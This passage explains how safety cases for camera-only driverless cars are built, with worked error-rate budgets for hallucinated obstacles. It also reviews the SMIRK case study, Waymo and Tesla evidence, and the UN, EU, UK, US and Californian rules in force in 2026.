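No test, monitor or audit can find every obstacle that the reconstruction leaves out, so a company that wants to remove the driver has to argue that the remaining errors are rare enough. It does this in a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Removing lidar weakens only some parts of that argument.

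### Claims, evidence and defeaters

A safety case consists of claims, evidence, and arguments that connect the two. "The car stops for any trailer that blocks its lane" is a claim. A test in which the network detected all 500 trailers is evidence. It supports the claim only if the trailers were typical of those on the road and detecting a trailer makes the car brake. The argument has to establish both. Engineers split a broad claim into narrower ones until they have evidence for each.

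A defeater is a reason the argument might fail. For example, a recording of a missed trailer would contradict the claim directly. If the test labels came from a depth network that confuses trailers with sky, the evidence is unreliable. If all 500 tests took place under grey skies, the result may be accurate but doesn't support a claim about bright skies.

A good safety case lists its defeaters and, for each one, either gives evidence against it or explains why the remaining doubt is tolerable. Otherwise, a company can easily collect only favourable evidence. For example, DVGT's 95% score on nuScenes would look impressive in a safety case but provide little evidence about pedestrians.

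### What the standards require

ISO 26262, whose second edition dates from 2018, covers harm from malfunctions in a car's electronics, such as a broken image sensor or corrupted memory. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and how easily the driver could prevent the harm. For the most serious hazards, the target is less than one dangerous random hardware failure in 100 million hours. But a car could meet ISO 26262 in full and still hallucinate geometry, because a network that mistakes a trailer for sky on a working computer has not malfunctioned in this sense.

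ISO 21448, published in 2022, deals with harm that occurs without a fault. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard's process, based on a late draft. Engineers look for weaknesses in the design and for conditions that trigger them. For example, a network's bias towards sky would be a weakness triggered by a pale trailer against a bright sky. The engineers test the dangerous scenarios they know about, search for others, and estimate how likely the car is to meet one they haven't found. The company has to decide how much evidence is enough.

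ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, applies these ideas to AI. It covers wrong outputs from a working network as well as design and hardware errors. According to ISO, it deals with safety requirements, data quality and completeness, protective measures in the system's design, testing, and the evidence for a safety argument. Under the data heading, DVGT's developers would have to justify training on depth labels whose shape came from another network. The document is a provisional specification that ISO has listed for revision since February 2026. BSI's *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025) applies parts of it to a learned object detector.

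UL 4600, an American standard whose third edition came out in 2023, covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. It requires a safety case, an independent assessment of that case, and indicators that show after release whether the claims still hold. It lists many topics that the case must address, but it doesn't set a pass mark.

AMLAS is a University of York method for building the part of a safety case that concerns a learned component. Its six stages cover scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment, and involve 34 documents and other records. AMLAS requires that the verification data had no influence on the training.

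None of these standards sets a maximum rate for erased obstacles or requires a particular sensor, so a company has to derive its own limits and defend them.

### Building the case for a camera-only car

The safety case would first define the operational design domain, because every later claim applies only within it. Ordinary weather categories are too coarse for a car that relies on cameras, since a low sun can blind them on a dry, clear day. The domain's limits should use quantities the car can check as it drives, such as the sun's height and direction, the light level, the visibility and its own speed. Some limits depend on each other. Suppose tests show that the network reliably detects a stationary car 40 metres away in fog of a certain density. With the half-second delay and 7 m/s² of braking used in earlier examples, the car must drive no faster than about 20 m/s (72 km/h) in that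 fog.

Each kind of hallucination then becomes a hazard with its own limit. Suppose the company allows each kind to cause at most one severe crash per 100 million miles. The acceptable error rate depends on how often the situation arises and how often an error leads to a severe crash. These figures are illustrative:

| Hallucination | Assumption | Highest acceptable rate |
|---|---|---|
| Invented obstacle | 1 in 10,000 needless hard stops causes a severe crash | 1 hard stop per 10,000 miles |
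| Erased obstacle | An obstacle blocks the road every 1,000 miles, and every miss causes a severe crash | 1 in 100,000 encounters |
| Displaced surface | The same obstacles, but 1 in 10 late stops causes a severe crash | 1 in 10,000 encounters |
| Object kept after it has gone | 1 in 100,000 needless slowdowns causes a severe crash | 1 slowdown per 1,000 miles |
| Guessed hidden shape | Someone steps out of hidden space every 10,000 miles, and every wrong guess causes a severe crash | 1 in 10,000 encounters |

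Together, these limits would allow five severe crashes per 100 million miles. A company could make each limit five times stricter to allow no more than one in total. Meeting all the limits at once is harder than meeting any one of them, because reducing erased obstacles tends to increase invented ones, and vice versa.

The evidence for each limit has to measure the same thing as the limit. Engineers can support a claim that the network misses fewer than 1 obstacle in 100,000 by counting missed obstacles with lidar-equipped reference cars, on a test track or in a simulator that reproduces the network's errors. An average depth error of 5% can't support that claim because it doesn't show how many obstacles the network missed.

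The safety case also needs claims that the car detects some of its own errors while driving and that it responds safely to those it detects. Slowing down gently is usually safe, but a hard stop in traffic is itself a hazard. Suppose a monitor gives one false alarm every 100 miles and the car brakes hard each time. Over 100 million miles, the car would make a million needless hard stops, which would cause 100 severe crashes under the assumption in the table. False alarms would have to be much rarer, or the car would have to respond much more gently at first.

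### The branch for erased obstacles

The limit for erased obstacles comes from multiplying three numbers:

severe crashes per mile = f × p × s

Here f is the number of blocking obstacles per mile, p is the chance that the network fails to detect one in time to stop, and s is the chance that such a miss causes a severe crash. If there is one blocking obstacle per 1,000 miles (f = 0.001), every miss causes a severe crash (s = 1), and the limit is one severe crash per 100 million miles, then p must stay below 1 in 100,000. By the 3/n rule, showing this with 95% confidence requires about 300,000 encounters without a miss.

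The values of f and s also need evidence. If blocking obstacles are ten times as common in one city, p has to be ten times lower there. Setting s to 1 is cautious, because many misses at low speed would cause only minor damage.

A fleet that meets one obstacle every 1,000 miles has to drive 300 million miles to meet 300,000 of them. Tesla's *Article 39*, a collection of evidence for the European approval of FSD, reports nearly 2 billion miles of supervised driving in 2025. At that rate, Tesla's customers would cover the distance in about eight weeks. A driver who brakes or steers around an obstacle also helps engineers find the encounter in the data. But drivers often act before the software has to, so engineers would still need to work out for each encounter whether the network would have detected the obstacle in time.

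A monitor can reduce the number of encounters needed. If it catches a share m of the misses early enough for the car to stop, the limit becomes

p(1 − m) ≤ 1/100,000

With m at 90%, the network itself may miss 1 obstacle in 10,000, and showing that takes only about 30,000 failure-free encounters.

This tenfold reduction depends on how engineers measured the 90%. Suppose they tested the monitor on errors they created by blurring images, but most real misses are pale trailers that the network mistakes for sky. If the monitor catches only 10% of real misses, a network that misses 1 obstacle in 10,000 leaves 9 undetected misses in 100,000 encounters, nine times the limit.

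Testing the monitor on the network's natural misses is difficult, because a network that passes the 30,000-encounter test has not produced any. To show with 95% confidence that the monitor catches at least 90% of misses, engineers need to collect about 29 independent misses and the monitor must catch them all. If the network misses 1 obstacle in 10,000, that takes about 290,000 encounters, which eliminates nearly all of the saving. Gottschalk and colleagues reached a similar result for pairs of sensors.

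Engineers can collect misses faster by seeking them out, for example by parking pale trailers on a test track under bright skies or running the network on every recording in which an earlier version failed. This is probably the most practical approach, but the safety case then needs an argument that these misses resemble those that will occur on the road.

After release, the company keeps testing the claim. A fleet that drives 6 million miles a week would meet about 6,000 blocking obstacles. If the true rate of uncaught misses were exactly at the limit, the company would expect 0.06 a week, and the chance of two or more in one week would be about 0.2%. Two confirmed misses in a week should therefore be enough to suspend the claim and restrict where the cars drive until engineers find the cause.

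### What removing lidar changes

Much of the safety case stays the same without lidar. The car still has to predict what other drivers will do, obey traffic rules and cope with a failed computer. The claims that change concern what the car can measure and how it can check itself:

| Claim | Evidence that disappears | Proposed substitute | Defeater that stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car knows distances accurately enough to brake | A timed echo from the object | Audits with lidar-equipped reference cars; stereo matching where cameras overlap | Errors may be larger on unfamiliar roads or beyond the range of the audit |
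| The network does not erase obstacles | Lidar points in space that the network reports as free | Audits, track tests, checks on how outlines grow | The same error can affect every camera and every image |
| The car detects dark objects at night | Echoes that don't depend on outside light | Raw photon counts, headlights, shorter operating hours | Too little light may reach the camera to separate the object from the road |
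| The car notices when its cameras cannot see | Disagreement between camera and lidar | A trained degradation detector | It may react too late, as in the crashes NHTSA is investigating |
| The simulator reproduces the network's errors | Object positions from lidar | Inserted objects, copies of track tests | The simulator may share the network's blind spots |
| The car can stop safely if glare blinds a camera | A sensor that still works | The remaining cameras, the last good scene | Low sun can blind several cameras at once |

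A company can settle some of these doubts by collecting more data or by restricting where and when its cars drive. With enough reference drives, it could establish how accurate the network's distance estimates are on a given set of roads. If the network can't detect a dark animal at night, the company can keep its cars off unlit streets or make them drive more slowly there.

Erased obstacles are harder to deal with. An audit can show that they were rare on the roads the reference cars covered, but it can't help a customer's car when its network erases a trailer. A lidar on that car could still detect the trailer.

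The camera-only case also has fewer claims to prove. It doesn't need evidence that the camera and lidar are synchronized and aligned, that false lidar detections won't cause needless braking, or that the software handles conflicting sensor data well. But having fewer claims to prove doesn't help show that the network detects trailers.

A car with lidar needs a safety case too. Its makers have to show that the lidar detects the obstacles the camera misses, that the software acts on them, and that fog, mud or shared training labels don't cause both sensors to fail together too often. They also need evidence of how well the car detects glass.

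The lidar's success rate, like a monitor's, has to be measured on the objects the camera misses. Cao and colleagues' lidar detector found only 42% of the objects that their camera detector had missed. At that rate, the 300,000 encounters in the worked example would fall only to about 174,000. A lidar should do much better on a trailer across the road, but that also needs evidence.

Lidar makes that evidence much easier to collect. Whenever it detects an obstacle that the camera network has missed, the car can record the disagreement, even if nobody brakes or crashes. Engineers can collect these natural misses and use them to improve the camera network and to test any monitor.

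### SMIRK, a complete published case

Companies rarely publish a whole safety case, so the one Borg and colleagues wrote for SMIRK is useful despite its narrow scope. SMIRK is an emergency-braking system that exists only in a simulator. Its radar first detects an object that the car would hit within four seconds. A network with about 7.5 million parameters then looks for a pedestrian in the camera image, and a second network, part of what the team calls a safety cage, rejects images that don't resemble the training data. If the image passes both checks, the car brakes at full force.

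Borg and colleagues severely restricted the operational design domain. The car drives on a single-lane country road in clear daylight, with the sun overhead, at no more than 70 km/h. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who is upright and either standing still or moving in a straight line. The sensors are never dirty. Even so, they report that the safety case became large.

In SMIRK, the radar finds the obstacle and supplies the time to collision, so the camera network never has to reconstruct the scene. SMIRK therefore provides little evidence about whether a camera-only car would detect a trailer, and it brakes only for pedestrians.

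Engineers who had not developed the network tested it on about 209,000 simulated images. The requirements allowed it to miss up to 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres and to make false detections within 80 metres in up to 0.1% of images.

| Result | Limit | Network alone | With the safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | 7% | 165 (0.18%) | 2,927 (3.2%) |
| False detections within 80 m | 0.1% | 330 (0.21%) | 23 (0.015%) |

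Without the safety cage, the network exceeded the limit on false detections. The cage corrected this but also rejected many real pedestrians, so misses rose almost eighteenfold. The trade-off made sense for SMIRK because it assists a human driver. The team judged that a driver could easily brake for a pedestrian the system had missed but could not counteract needless braking. In a driverless car, nobody could brake for the missed pedestrian, so the same cage would be much harder to justify.

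The results also show why a safety case needs independent readers. One requirement was that the system miss a pedestrian in two or more images in at most 1% of five-image sequences. In the verification tests with the safety cage, this happened in 2.3% of sequences, so the system failed the requirement as written. The team recorded a pass because it used a limit of 3% in its results table.

SMIRK's limits are also much looser than those a driverless car would need. They apply to single images, whereas the worked example counts whole encounters. The pedestrian images in the verification set come from only 1,848 simulated scenarios, which differ mainly in the pedestrian's appearance, speed, direction and starting position. Even if these scenarios were independent and SMIRK had passed them all, the 3/n rule would show only that it fails in fewer than about 1 in 600 such encounters.

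In 25 tests of the whole braking system, SMIRK always braked as soon as the radar issued an alert. It avoided a collision in 23 tests. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres ahead.

### What companies have published

According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025), the industry has no consensus on how to build the case for deployment. In *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025) set out twelve criteria that Waymo reviews before it approves a new release. They also mention two other driverless-vehicle companies that have published material. Aurora has released the structure and topics of its safety case, and Gatik has a framework for having its own case assessed.

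Several of Waymo's criteria would cover hallucinated geometry. Under one, engineers compare the software in collision-avoidance tests with a model of an unimpaired driver who is always watching the danger. Under another, they compare predicted crash rates, separated by severity, with human rates. A third covers cars that stop or slow improperly, as they usually would for a hallucinated obstacle.

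For high-severity crashes, Waymo also tracks how often its engineers discover new scenarios that could cause serious injury. The rate helps them judge whether they have missed any hazards, such as a situation in which the reconstruction erases a trailer. If they still find new kinds of dangerous scenario every week, their list is incomplete. If they find very few, the list may be nearly complete, or they may be looking in the wrong places.

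Favarò and colleagues wrote the criteria to apply to any technology, so a camera-only company could use them. They left out the numerical targets, so outsiders can see what Waymo measures but not what result would stop a release. They also say that it isn't currently possible to add up every source of risk in a single calculation, so Waymo weighs results from several methods together. The worked example above is therefore simpler than a real safety case would be, but a reader can check it.

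Tesla has published more results but less of the argument for driverless use. Tesla reports that, on each class of road, Teslas using FSD had 40% to 69% fewer major collisions per mile than Teslas driven manually with active safety features. It also reports 793,000 miles of engineering tests in eight European countries without a collision caused by FSD, and more than 230,000 scenario tests on fixed routes in six cities without a safety-critical event.

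These results are encouraging for a supervised system. Tesla argues that judging FSD only by its manoeuvres would be "a fundamental mischaracterization of its safety design", because the driver's ability to take over also contributes to safety. That argument is reasonable at Level 2, but it also means Tesla can't use the collision rates to support the driverless Cybercab.

The test totals also provide less evidence about blocking obstacles than their size suggests. If cars met one such obstacle every 1,000 miles, the European engineering tests would have included about 800, enough to show at best that the miss rate was below about 1 in 260. The 230,000 scenario tests each involved a predefined road feature, such as a traffic light, roundabout or crosswalk, so they weren't 230,000 encounters with unexpected obstacles.

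Tesla also acknowledges that its fleet-wide comparisons don't control for weather or lighting. Drivers choose when to use FSD, so if many of them switch it off in fog, its record will look better than if it had to drive in every condition. The tests on fixed routes separate results by weather and time of day, but they cover far fewer miles.

### What regulators require in December 2026

The most important new rules are the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, which the United Nations' vehicle-standards forum approved in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). One is a global technical regulation, which countries can incorporate into their own laws. The other, UN Regulation 185, is for countries that approve vehicle types before sale. The United Nations (2026) sent it to member countries on 30 July, and it will take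 effect after six months unless more than one-fifth of them object.

The UN rules require a manufacturer to run a safety management system, submit a safety case and report on its vehicles after release. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* notes that the rules rely more on these duties than on fixed tests with a pass mark. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, said the draft standard was the safety of a "competent and careful human driver" and objected that this comparison means little without objective criteria for measuring it.

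Manufacturers also have to show that their simulations, track tests and road tests are credible, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. For hallucinated geometry, this should mean showing that the simulator reproduces the network's misses, because a simulator that is credible for lane changes may not be credible for a pale trailer. The track test with a real trailer suggested earlier would provide suitable evidence.

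The UN rules leave many decisions to the authorities that apply them. A guidance document on test environments and the structure of safety cases went to the forum's November session. The working group's next agenda, as listed by GlobalAutoRegs, still includes end-to-end systems and harm that occurs without a fault.

The EU has had its own approval rules for fully driverless vehicles since 2022, which also require manufacturers to show that their simulation tools are credible. Tesla's supervised system instead used an exemption for new technology under Article 39 of the EU's vehicle-approval law. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, granted it provisional approval on 10 April 2026. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* says that the authority analysed Tesla's data and carried out more than 1,000 test runs of its own.

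Other EU countries can make their own assessments. In June, Finland's transport agency was examining the system's safety in local conditions (Traficom, 2026). In *Questions regarding the Approval of FSD Supervised*, ETSC, a European road-safety group, asks RDW to publish the evidence that led it to conclude that the system improves safety. Outsiders can read Tesla's summary, but they also need to know how RDW tested the claims in it.

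In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires driverless cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The government has planned to bring the act fully into force in the second half of 2027.

US federal rules do not require a safety case. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and NHTSA usually steps in only after the vehicles are on the road. In its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), NHTSA asked for public comments on the draft UN rules, but the United States can decline to adopt them if it gives its reasons in writing. *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026), a review by the law firm Covington, describes federal policy in the first half of 2026 as continuing to relax rules for manufacturers. If the country adopts safety cases, Consumer Reports wants independent experts to check them, because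 otherwise they could become "unreviewed self-attestations".

California requires more under rules it adopted on 28 April 2026. Before deploying light driverless vehicles commercially, a company must prepare a structured safety case and complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The state can also restrict a fleet's speed or the weather in which it operates. The required mileage would reveal a very poor system but can't show that erased obstacles are rare. At the rate assumed above, a car would meet about 100 blocking obstacles in 100,000 miles. Detecting all of them would show only that it misses fewer than about 3%, so the safety case has to provide assurance about rarer errors.

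Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) adds that a company needs a modified permit if it makes any of seven specified changes, such as altering the level of automation or the days of operation. The company must also meet further mileage and safety-case requirements.

China is preparing a national regulation based on the UN draft. Its representative told a UN meeting in January 2026 that the Chinese version would have additional and more detailed provisions.

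None of these rules appears to require lidar or any other particular sensor. *UN automated driving regulation* (Gardner, 2026) describes the UN approach as technology-neutral and based on performance. Regulators could still set a demanding test of what a car must detect. In a 2024 Consumer Reports survey, 79% of American adults supported a "vision test" for driverless cars, to check that they detect and respond to people, vehicles and objects as well as a human driver would. Such a test could include a pale trailer against a bright sky and a pedestrian in dark clothes on an unlit road, and a camera-only car would have to pass the same test as a car with lidar.
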